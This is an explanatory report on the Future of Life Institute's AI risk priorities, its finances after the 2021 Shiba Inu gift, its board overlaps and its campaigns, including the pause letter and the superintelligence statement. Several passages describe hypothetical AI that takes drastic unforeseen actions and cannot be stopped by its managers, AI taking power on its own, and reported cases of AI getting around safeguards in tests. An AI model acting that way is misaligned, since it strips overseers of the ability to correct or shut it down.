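# The Future of Life Institute's AI threat priorities: its campaigns and its grants since the 2021 cryptocurrency gift

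## What is the Future of Life Institute, and which three AI threats does it stress?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce extreme risks from technology, above all from artificial intelligence. Its founders in 2014 were the cosmologists Max Tegmark of MIT and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Tufts University. FLI drew worldwide attention in March 2023 with an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 had already freed it from ordinary fundraising.

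The Future of Life Institute stresses three dangers in its work on AI. People could lose control of advanced AI systems, armies could let machines decide whom to kill, and AI could give a very small group decisive power.

### Founders, board and staff

FLI's online timeline, *Our history*, begins in May 2014 with a launch event at MIT. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre that Tallinn had also founded, reported the event in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel of five, two of them geneticists. CSER described FLI's mission as to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future, with no mention of AI. FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* now gives the mission as to "advocate for a human future"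 by steering technology, "in particular advanced AI", towards "pro-human outcomes". Advocacy has thus replaced support for research in the mission, although the notes to FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 still use the earlier wording.

The five founders still make up the whole board. Aguirre is president and chief executive and Tegmark is founder and chair, according to FLI's *Our people*. The policy team and the board decide FLI's policy positions, and FLI says that Tallinn, a director, is the only donor involved in those decisions. Aguirre also sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations, and the Lightcone Foundation, which supplied nearly all of FLI's income in 2025. These are related organisations, meaning separate legal bodies that share directors or officers with FLI. The separation is partly formal, since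 FLI pays staff and other costs for some of them under cost-sharing agreements and claims the money back.

Volunteers ran FLI at first, and Krakovna coordinated them. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22 staff. By July 2026 there were 38, counting Aguirre. They work from offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington, and many work from home. Twenty work on policy, six on communications, four on a programme called Futures, and seven on operations and grants. Only one person has the word "grants" in her job title, though grants to other organisations made up 58% of FLI's spending in 2025.

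### What it does

FLI's work falls into three kinds: policy advocacy, public communication and grantmaking.

The policy staff draft proposals, advise officials and press for laws. They pushed for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems, which are models that can do many tasks, and the Act that came into force in August 2024 covers them. In California they backed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They also run the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts assess how seriously AI companies take safety. The first edition covered six companies, and the summer 2026 edition covered nine.

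FLI's communication work consists of films, a podcast, open letters, advertising and contests. In 2024, it ran a contest called Superintelligence Imagined, with prizes for work explaining the risks of highly advanced AI to the general public. The contest received more than 180 entries, and *Writing Doom*, a short film about the writers' room of a television series, won $20,000 of the $70,000 in prizes.

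FLI began making grants in 2015, with seed money from Elon Musk, through what it describes as the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. It now funds doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, supports organisations directly and holds open competitions. Its Futures programme overlaps with both communication and grantmaking, since it uses storytelling and forecasting to explore good outcomes from technology and has also run its own grant competitions.

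### Three focus areas, three AI threats

FLI officially has three focus areas. *Artificial Intelligence*, its introduction to the first, names nuclear weapons and biotechnology as the other two. *Our mission* follows this division only loosely, listing FLI's present priorities as advanced AI, militarised AI, nuclear war and "new pro-social platforms", and placing biological risk further down, beside climate change and biodiversity.

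The three AI threats overlap with several of these areas. Militarised AI is part of the AI focus area in one list and a separate priority in the other. FLI's *Our work* includes a project on "AI convergence", the way AI can worsen nuclear, biological and cyber threats. It also includes a film, *Artificial Escalation*, about AI in nuclear command systems. Money for work on nuclear war can therefore also fund work on AI.

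Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down advanced AI systems. FLI gives the example of a company that tells such a system to maximise its profits. The system might then use drastic methods that nobody at the company foresaw, and it could pursue a charitable goal just as destructively. This becomes loss of control if the managers try to stop the system and can't. FLI worries most about superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. It thinks the danger comes from the intelligence itself rather than from any one method of doing harm, and compares this to a chess program, which beats human players without depending on a specific move. By that reasoning, banning a few dangerous methods would not help much.

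An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. For example, a soldier might release a small drone over a town with a description of the people it is to kill. The drone is an autonomous weapon if it finds a match and fires without anyone approving the strike, but not if a pilot watches the video and pulls the trigger, no matter how much software helps fly it. FLI objects to "certain narrow classes" of weapons, notably those that leave the decision to kill entirely to algorithms, rather than to all military AI. This threat overlaps with loss of control, because a military could also lose control of a system designed solely to do harm.

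AI-driven power concentration means that AI gives a few governments, companies, people or AI systems decisive economic, political or informational power. FLI worries that a small group of AI companies could build systems that take over work across whole industries, eliminating jobs and competitors. Large populations would then depend on those companies for what they need, and the companies would have more power than elected governments. FLI also worries that a government could use AI to watch and manipulate its citizens so thoroughly that nobody could vote it out or organise against it. It fears that either change would be irreversible.

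### How FLI connects them

FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) gives the fullest account of how these fears fit together. It has four parts. In the first, on extreme risk, FLI opposes AI that could bring political chaos, biological, nuclear or cyber catastrophe, or "loss of control of or to" superhuman systems. The quoted phrase covers both systems that nobody controls and systems that take control themselves. The second part covers power concentration. In the third, on pausing advanced AI, FLI demands a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence. In the last, on human empowerment, FLI favors AI for particular problems, such as curing diseases or tutoring children. FLI believes that most of the benefits people want from AI do not require superintelligence.

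FLI's position statement has no separate part on autonomous weapons. It mentions them only in one item in a list of FLI's work on extreme risk, alongside nuclear command. That is surprisingly little, given that FLI employs a head of military AI governance and has published a monthly newsletter on the subject and a database of weapons. Anyone who judged FLI's priorities from the statement alone would underrate its weapons work.

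FLI links power concentration to loss of control much more explicitly. It argues that an AI system capable of controlling much of politics, society and finance for somebody else could also do so "on its own". A company that wanted AI to run much of an economy on its behalf would need a system that could move money, manage production and persuade people with little human help. The system would still have those abilities if the company lost control of it, and the power would then be the system's own. This is why FLI counts future AI, along with governments and corporations, among the possible holders of concentrated power.

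To take over, a system able to run an economy for itself would also have to pursue aims its owners did not want, and they would have to fail to stop it. FLI supplies this premise in its case for a pause, where it calls superintelligent systems likely to be "unpredictable, uncontrollable, unalignable". Someone who thinks engineers can make such systems reliably obedient will reject the worry about a machine takeover but still accept the one about monopolies.

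Research that solved the control problem could still leave power concentration untouched. A government could oppress its citizens with AI that does exactly what it is told, and better control over AI would then make things worse by strengthening whoever gives the orders. Aguirre has since taken a harder line in the study *Control Inversion*, arguing that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, anyone who hopes to rule through superintelligence will lose power along with everyone else, and human power concentration is mainly a danger of the weaker systems that come before it.

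### Words, campaigns and grants

An outsider can look for FLI's priorities in its public statements, its spending on its own campaigns, and its grants. Its accounts list grants separately from its other work. In 2025 FLI gave $26.7 million to other charitable organisations and spent $17.6 million on its remaining programmes, including $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $4.5 million on staff. In 2024, when it spent much less, it put $8.4 million into grantmaking, $5.3 million into policy work and $2.1 million into education and outreach.

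The three might not match for innocent reasons. An open letter costs little to write and can warn of several dangers at once. Diplomacy costs mostly salaries and air fares, so work such as FLI's participation in conferences on autonomous weapons in Freetown and Vienna in April 2024 would not appear in a list of grants. Fellowships would appear there, and they cover tuition, living costs and research for years at a time. FLI also reserves its grants for problems that are, in its words, "otherwise insufficiently resourced", so it could consider a danger important but give little grant money to reduce it because other donors already do. A grant also needs a recipient able to do the work.

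Another, less innocent possibility is that an organisation talks about whatever moves the public but funds what its directors believe in. A mismatch between what it says and what it funds cannot prove this, but it does show where to look for evidence.

Many grants are also hard to assign to one threat. In 2024 FLI gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for a project on AI and global risk that covered nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, lethal autonomy and cyber security. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.85 million in general support, which it could spend on any of its work. The total for each threat depends a good deal on how such grants are classified.

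### The documents and terms behind the figures

A Form 990 is the public return that many US nonprofits file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. They pay no income tax on their charitable work, and in exchange they disclose their finances. The IRS's *About Form 990, Return of Organization Exempt from Income Tax* lists the schedules that contain the details, including Schedule I for grants to recipients in the United States, Schedule F for activities abroad, Schedule C for lobbying, and Schedule R for related organisations.

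A charity's Form 990 can correct the impression that its own publications give. FLI's annual report for 2024 puts its income that year at about $85,000 and says its endowment covered the rest of its costs. But its Form 990 for the same year shows revenue of $21.3 million, according to *Future Of Life Institute*, an entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings. The database covers FLI's returns from 2014 to 2024. For 2025, the audited accounts give FLI's total grants but not the recipients, and FLI's *2025 Grants* lists only "some of the institutional grants" of that year.

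FLI uses the word "endowment" loosely. In the strict sense, found in the glossary of the nonprofit data service Candid, an endowment is money that a charity invests permanently so that the income supports its work. FLI's accounts show no donor restrictions on its net assets, so it can spend the principal.

A donor-advised fund is a charitable account at another institution. According to the IRS, once the donor has paid money in, the institution has legal control over it and the donor can only advise on where it should go. In practice, the account holder recommends a grant and the institution makes it. This makes the money harder to trace, because the grant appears in the institution's tax return and not in that of the person or charity that recommended it.

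A request for proposals is a public call for grant applications on a subject the funder chooses. According to Candid's *What is a Request for Proposal (RFP)?*, it lets a funder take the initiative "rather than just reacting to what comes in". The subject is therefore good evidence of what the funder wants done, but weaker evidence of how much the funder cares. In 2024 FLI called for research on how AI might affect the United Nations' goals on poverty, health care, energy and climate change. It received more than 100 applications, most of them from the Global South, and paid ten applicants $15,000 each. These awards totaled $150,000, less than a tenth of FLI's one grant to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

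## Where did the cryptocurrency gift go, and who controls it now?

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made the 2021 gift. FLI now holds almost none of the money. It converted the coins into several hundred million dollars, lost part of that in falling markets, and gave nearly all of the rest to other charities in 2022. About half went to two new foundations whose directors were FLI's founders. The larger of them, the Lightcone Foundation, now covers almost all of FLI's expenses. Roughly $180 million more left FLI in 2022 and is not accounted for by its known American grantees.

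### The coins and their sale

Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and is named after a Japanese dog breed. Its anonymous creator, known as Ryoshi, launched it in August 2020 and claimed to have given half of all the coins to Buterin. Fortune (2021) reported Ryoshi's explanation that "there is no greatness without vulnerability". Buterin could wreck the project by selling his coins, but SHIB would "grow and survive" as long as he kept them. While he held them, half the supply stayed off the market.

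In May 2021 Buterin started to give the coins away. To reach them he had to copy a 78-digit number from a piece of paper in his backpack, according to a CoinDesk story of March 2026 that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. He sold what he could for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Then he split the remaining SHIB in half. One half went to CryptoRelief, a fund for fighting COVID-19 in India. The other half went to FLI, which had shown him a plan that covered all the major extreme risks as well as "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives". (Pro-epistemics work helps people find out what is true.)

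Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for its half. The coins were worth far more on paper, but there were too few buyers at the market price, so selling a large number would push the price down. SHIB had already fallen by 33% after Buterin's donations, a drop that wiped nearly $4 billion off its total market value, according to Fortune. FLI nevertheless raised roughly $500 million, at least 20 times what he had expected.

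FLI received a total of $13.5 million in contributions in its first seven years, from 2014 to 2020, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's database. A gift of $25 million would have been nearly twice that total, and $500 million was 37 times as much.

### Why the published figures differ

The gift is usually valued at $665.8 million. Charities record donated property at its market value on the day they receive it, so this is roughly the number of coins multiplied by their price that day. Fortune's figures give a similar estimate. It put Buterin's Indian donation at a tenth of the available coins, and the whole currency's value after the crash at $7.6 billion. If FLI's half was about as large as the Indian one, it was worth some $760 million at that price.

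FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, so other donors must have given about $4.7 million. It also reported a net loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. FLI had paid nothing for the coins, but it recorded a loss whenever it sold them for less than the value on its books. The loss probably came partly from the discount that big sellers face in a thin market and partly from a fall in SHIB's price before FLI could sell. FLI probably sold most of its coins before October 2021, when SHIB reached its record price, because selling then would have produced a large gain. The $123.6 million is a net figure for all assets, so it may also include losses on assets FLI bought with the proceeds.

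In 2022 FLI lost another $90.0 million on sales. At least some of that loss probably came from ordinary investments, because FLI by then owned enough listed securities to give Lightcone $112.6 million worth of them. Both shares and cryptocurrencies fell sharply that year.

Subtracting both years' sale losses from the contributions leaves about $457 million, but this is too high. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 put the total investment loss for 2022 at $150.8 million, which is $60.8 million more than the loss on sales. The extra loss must have been on assets that FLI did not sell. Most of it cannot have been on assets that FLI kept, since FLI had only $11.4 million in investments at the end of the year. Most likely, FLI gave away assets that had lost value while it owned them. Including this loss, investment losses reduced the 2021 contributions to about $396 million.

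The full path, in millions of dollars, looks like this:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets on 1 January | 2.4 | 537.1 |
| Contributions | 670.5 | 0.02 |
| Interest and dividends | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Loss on sales of assets | −123.6 | −90.0 |
| Other changes in value | +1.2 | −60.8 |
| Grants and all other spending | −16.1 | −379.0 |
| Net assets on 31 December | 537.1 | 11.6 |

(Small differences come from rounding.)

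Buterin's figure fits this record fairly well. If the whole loss on sales in 2021 came from SHIB, FLI received about $542 million for coins it had booked at $665.8 million. His figure is a round number for the sale proceeds, and the larger figure is a valuation from before the sale. FLI had less than either amount left to spend on its mission, closer to $400 million.

### The transfers of 2022

FLI made $372.7 million in grants in 2022, up from $16.1 million in total spending the year before.

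Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a database for grant seekers, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation. It dates both grants to 2025, which can't be right, because FLI's grants that year totaled $26.7 million. Lightcone reported contributions of $162,587,667, the same amount to the dollar, on its 2022 tax return, which is available on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit filings. Of this, $112.6 million was in listed securities and the rest was presumably cash.

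The Future of Life Foundation's return for 2022, also on Siviq, likewise matches FLI's grant of $25,025,000. The foundation spent nothing that year and kept the money in cash. This grant is separate from FLI's $25 million research programme, which paid for work on AI safety and other risks.

FLI's third large grant on record is $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages donor-advised funds. Lightcone made a separate payment of the same size to the foundation in 2022, out of money it had just received from FLI. Lightcone explained on its tax return that it had set up a donor-advised fund there and "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. FLI almost certainly made its own grant in 2021, although Kindora dates it to 2024. FLI's grants from 2019 to 2021 totaled $13.9 million, according to Intellispect, another site that compiles tax data,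 and its total spending in 2019 and 2020 was under $2 million, so a $10 million grant fits only in 2021. Counting it among the 2022 grants would understate how much money is still unaccounted for.

Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation together received $187.6 million in 2022, which leaves $185.1 million. Kindora also lists $6.7 million in smaller American grants that could date from either 2022 or 2023. Even if all of them belong to 2022, more than $178 million remains, nearly half of what FLI gave away that year. (A further $6.5 million for Lightcone must have come later, since it does not appear in Lightcone's receipts for 2022.)

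It is more likely that the money went abroad than that Kindora missed a grant. Kindora's list for 2024 matches FLI's own return for that year completely, but such lists come from Schedule I, which leaves out foreign recipients. FLI's 2024 return, as Siviq reproduces it, breaks down foreign grants by region, such as $665,111 for sub-Saharan Africa, without naming recipients. A very large foreign grant in 2022 could have been reported the same way.

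Future of Life Institute Europe is one possible recipient. Lightcone's return for 2022 lists it as a related organisation, with an address in Geneva and grantmaking as its main activity. The $60.8 million loss on assets that FLI did not sell also suggests that a large grant besides Lightcone's was made in securities or other assets. If the whole loss had fallen on the $112.6 million of securities that went to Lightcone, those securities would have lost about 35% of their value, a poor result even for 2022. This circumstantial evidence makes a foreign transfer plausible, and Geneva the obvious place to look, but it does not prove that the money went there.

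According to Lightcone's return, FLI, the Future of Life Foundation and Lightcone control the Geneva organisation, so if the money went there, it stayed under their control.

### How Lightcone pays for FLI

After the transfers, FLI had $11.6 million left, less than its spending for the next year. Lightcone then began to send money back, giving FLI $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025, a total of $70.5 million. The 2023 and 2024 gifts were investments, which FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for those years list as non-cash gifts. FLI sold investments to pay its costs.

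This explains the gap between FLI's two figures for its income in 2024. The smaller one, $85,000, covers only "individual and new donors", according to FLI's *Finances*. It is close to the $86,620 that the tax return shows from donors other than related organisations. The "endowment" that paid for the rest was Lightcone, a separate charity that *Finances* never mentions. Someone who read only that page would assume that FLI held a large reserve itself.

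FLI's reserve is small. It ended 2025 with total assets of $5.7 million, according to its accounts, after spending $46.2 million that year. At that rate, its assets would last about six weeks, and its $2.9 million in cash would last a little over three. Lightcone supplied 99% of its 2025 revenue, and all other donors together gave $36,821. FLI did no fundraising in 2025, although it says it always aims to diversify its funding.

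Lightcone's tax return for 2022 gives its purpose as supporting the Future of Life Foundation, not FLI. In US law it is a supporting organisation, which counts as a public charity because of its close tie to another one. Without that tie, a charity funded by a single donor would normally be a private foundation, which has to pay out a minimum amount each year and follow stricter rules on dealings with insiders.

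FLI has become a supporting organisation too. In its return for 2024, it reported that the charity it supports is the Future of Life Foundation, which it created in 2022. It counted all $17.4 million of its spending in 2024 as support, on the grounds that the two have the same mission.

This arrangement gives FLI no obvious legal claim to Lightcone's money. Lightcone's directors could stop paying for FLI's campaigns and fund other work with the same mission. They already fund related organisations. The Improve the News Foundation, which offers free access to news it considers unbiased, received $8.0 million from Lightcone over 2023 and 2024, according to Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*. FLI gave it another $8.3 million in several grants from 2021 onwards. The Beneficial AI Foundation received $1.9 million from Lightcone, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation received $10.75 million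 in addition to the $10 million of 2022.

### Who sits on the boards

What FLI could demand from Lightcone hardly matters in practice, because the same people have run both. In 2022, four of FLI's five directors made up the entire board of Lightcone and the board of the Future of Life Foundation.

| Body | Directors | Latest known assets |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn, Krakovna (2026) | $5.7 million, end of 2025 |
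| Future of Life Foundation | Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn (2022) | $25.0 million, end of 2022 |
| Lightcone Foundation | Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn (2022) | $174.4 million, probably end of 2024 |

Krakovna is the only FLI director who was not also on the board of Lightcone or the Future of Life Foundation. At Lightcone, Tegmark was president, Aguirre was secretary and Chita-Tegmark was treasurer. At the Future of Life Foundation, Aguirre replaced Tegmark as president at the end of October 2022. The boards may have changed since, but Aguirre was still on both at the end of 2025, and Kindora lists Tegmark as Lightcone's leader.

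Aguirre also sits on the boards of Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust. Wise Ancestors, which works to conserve biodiversity, received $169,000 from FLI in 2024. FLI reported that its directors had filed yearly disclosure statements and that it had identified no conflicts of interest that year.

Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, and together they had half the votes on each four-person board. Lightcone, FLI and the Future of Life Foundation each reported that they had no members and that nobody outside the board could choose directors or approve the board's decisions.

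The returns differ on how independent these directors are. Lightcone counted only one of its four as independent, presumably Tallinn, who took no pay. FLI had paid the other three directors in 2022: $466,421 to Tegmark, $391,144 to Aguirre and $91,827 to Chita-Tegmark. The Future of Life Foundation, which had the same four directors, counted all of them as independent and reported no pay for them from related organisations. Lightcone's count seems more realistic because it takes the FLI salaries into account. FLI paid none of its directors a salary before 2021.

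When Lightcone decides how much to give FLI, Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn are on both sides of the decision. Overlapping boards are common among charities that share a mission, and here they let founders who know the work move money to FLI quickly when it needs more. FLI also has two directors it counts as independent, and it reported that a committee of independent directors set pay for 2024. Of FLI's returns, ProPublica's database marks only the one for 2022 as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions. The mark does not identify the transactions, and Lightcone reported no conflicts for that year.

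FLI describes Buterin's gift as "unconditional" and states that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. He broke publicly with FLI's strategy in March 2026, but he has no say in how it uses the money.

### How long the money could last

Lightcone held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, nearly all of it in listed securities, with smaller amounts in private companies and hedge funds. Kindora's newest figures show assets of $174.4 million and yearly expenses of $34.1 million. Kindora dates them to 2026, but they probably describe 2024. The expenses almost certainly include FLI's $21.05 million, which FLI's accounts place in 2024, because the other grants Kindora lists total only $24.9 million, leaving out the old $10 million for the donor-advised fund.

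Lightcone thus grew by almost $27 million in two years while giving away $46 million. New gifts, including the $6.5 million from FLI, can explain some of this, but most of it probably came from rising markets, since US shares gained more than 20% in each of those years.

By the end of 2025 Lightcone had given FLI a further $45.2 million, which would reduce the $174.4 million to about $129 million. Lightcone's other grantees had been receiving about $10 million a year. If that continued, about $119 million was left, not counting any investment gains or new donations.

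FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025. If it keeps spending at that rate, $129 million would last 2.8 years from the end of 2025. If Lightcone's other grantees also continue to receive $10 million a year, $119 million would last 2.1 years. In either case the money would run out in 2028. Good returns might make it last several months longer, and a fall in share prices would make it run out sooner.

FLI's spending affects how long the money will last more than the markets do. At the 2024 rate of $17.4 million a year, the same money would last between four and seven years, but FLI has since more than doubled its spending. Its founders are spending the fund down, whatever FLI calls it. Lightcone's 2025 grant to FLI took about a quarter of Lightcone's assets, whereas a permanent endowment usually pays out around 5% a year, which in this case would be less than $9 million.

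Other reserves could make FLI's money last longer than these estimates. FLI and Lightcone have paid $30.75 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, apart from FLI's grants for named projects there. If all of it went into donor-advised funds and none has been spent, it would cover about eight months of FLI's spending at the 2025 rate. The Future of Life Foundation's original $25 million would cover another six or seven months, but the foundation has its own programmes to pay for. If the roughly $180 million from 2022 still exists and the founders can use it for FLI, it would add almost four years, and FLI could keep spending at its present rate into the early 2030s.

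## What has the institute said and funded on loss of control?

FLI has called for increasingly long limits on advanced AI: a six-month pause in 2023, a moratorium of at least 15 years in 2024, and a prohibition on superintelligence with no end date in 2025. Its grants on loss of control date back to 2015, and most pay for research on making AI safe and controllable. FLI's president now argues that nobody could control superintelligence, which makes the purpose of this research less clear.

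### From six months to no end date

On 22 March 2023, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI companies to quickly stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not. During the pause, the companies would write common safety rules, which outside experts would audit. FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

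Nine days after publishing the letter, which called for a pause of at least six months, FLI acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the work would "undoubtedly take longer". The letter already contained a standard with no time limit, which could have kept training stopped for years. FLI wanted companies to develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable.

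Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2023), counted more than 1,100 signatories a week after the letter's date, among them Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before FLI was ready to check names, and people maliciously added other people's names.

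No company paused. Six months later Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among their executives. FLI nevertheless counts the letter as a success because it started a public debate about regulation. That is a fair measure, but the fact that Tegmark was trying to change opinion affects how literally readers should take FLI's later demands.

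In its May 2024 position statement, FLI kept the call for a pause alongside the 15-year moratorium. The moratorium would end only when developers could give provable safety guarantees proportionate to the danger, and after "global deliberation and consent". Completely solving the control problem in 2030 would not shorten the moratorium.

Neither document explained how to measure a system's power or enforce a limit. Anthony Aguirre (2025) tried to explain both in *Keep the Future Human*. He wrote the essay in his own name, but FLI promoted it with a creative contest offering more than $100,000 in prizes. Aguirre believes the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a capable chatbot that only answers questions is general but passive. He argues that society can manage either with fairly ordinary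 rules, but that a system with all three properties could replace people wholesale and escape their control.

He proposed four measures:

- **Accounting.** Companies would report the computing behind every model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- **Caps.** No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total or run faster than 10²⁰ a second. By Aguirre's conversion, that speed needs about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
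- **Liability.** Developers of systems with all three properties would answer for any harm, whether or not they had been careless, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Weaker, narrower or more passive systems would escape the stricter rules.
- **Licensing.** Developers of the most capable systems would have to prove them safe and controllable before building them, while those of simpler ones might only have to notify a regulator.

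Aguirre's cap on training was looser than the pause FLI had called for in 2023. He set it above the amount of computing that any company had used to train a model by March 2025, and some of those models were already better than GPT-4. A company could therefore have obeyed the cap while training the kind of model that FLI had asked companies to stop training two years earlier.

He admitted that the cap would not stay effective for long. Research on image recognition suggests that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate applied to the most capable AI, a developer could match a March 2025 model by December 2026 with about a fifth of the computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and as chips improved, it would apply to ever smaller clusters of machines.

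### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is FLI's shortest appeal and has the most signatures, with 134,015, more than four times as many as the pause letter. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. FLI launched it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), although FLI's website dates it a month earlier. When the count was 71,390, about 5,000 of the signatures came from a petition that the campaign group Ekō ran with the same text.

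The signatories come from unusually different camps. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

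That breadth comes partly from what FLI left out. The text sets no minimum period, so scientific agreement in three years could end a prohibition that would last 15 under FLI's own position. FLI also did not define how many scientists make a consensus, which public has to agree, or by what procedure. Supporters disagree about what they signed. In the press release, Russell said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, while Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, an early commentary, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development today, because it would forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence.

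The release also overstated public support. FLI had commissioned a US poll in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present lack of it. Tegmark presented the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes people who have no opinion and people who want some regulation but no prohibition. The 64% is the better measure of support for FLI's demand.

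In 2023 FLI wanted to stop the next generation of models for a few months. By 2025 its demand was narrower but longer. It wanted to stop superintelligence, which did not yet exist, for as long as necessary, while companies went on building the models it had once tried to halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took up the idea in September 2026, when they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to the newsletter *AI 185*.

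### Self-improving AI and the attack on Anthropic

In autumn 2026 FLI turned to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds better AI still. Companies were already doing this. FLI fears that each round could be faster than the last, until people can no longer follow or stop the process.

On 21 September, at the opening of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office. They cited recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards in tests. Three days later, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the diplomacy but wanted every country to act at once. He asked for licences before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant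 harm, and the exclusion of companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also demanded a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement".

FLI's policy director asked for less on 28 September. Mark Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted governments to press companies to "limit the use" of self-improvement until research had made it safe. He also opposed any deal that would shield companies from liability, and called for investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. (Three other organisations issued their own appeal to limit self-improvement, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), on the same day as Aguirre's.)

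A halt and a limit are different policies, and neither man said at what point self-improvement should be forbidden. Most AI companies now use AI to write code. An engineer who reviews that code before using it is still in charge, but nobody is when a system designs and trains its successor unsupervised. FLI's objection applies most clearly to unsupervised systems, but its evidence often concerns AI-written code that engineers review.

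The campaign against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows this confusion. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, FLI pointed out that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code and called this proof that the recursive loop was "in full swing". In the same release, Aguirre defined the danger as AI that can "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors". A high share of AI-written code does not show that anyone has built such AI, although FLI also cited a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that AI might soon dramatically speed up its progress. FLI also objected that Anthropic had dropped promises to pause unsafe development while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that self-improvement should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

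FLI opened the release by claiming that "experts agree" this pursuit will rapidly create uncontrollable systems. In its general introduction to AI, FLI makes the much weaker claim that more than half of AI experts see a one in ten chance of human extinction. Many people who think a one in ten risk is intolerable would still not agree that loss of control *will* happen.

The release publicised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to win investors and political influence while racing to build self-improving AI. Tegmark, Aguirre and FLI's chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, all signed. But FLI probably did not organise the statement. Both of its contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, also signed. FLI's release also quotes the statement as calling on people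 to "curb Anthropic's political influence", words that do not appear in the published version, though FLI may have been working from an earlier draft.

The other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, three Fields medallists, the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, known for wanting faster AI development. They could agree that Anthropic should not be trusted with great power without supporting a ban on superintelligence.

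### How FLI grades the companies

FLI judges AI companies more systematically in its AI Safety Index. It gathers evidence from public documents and a voluntary company survey, and a panel of experts grades the companies. The panel for the summer 2026 edition had seven experts on AI and governance. Five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition.

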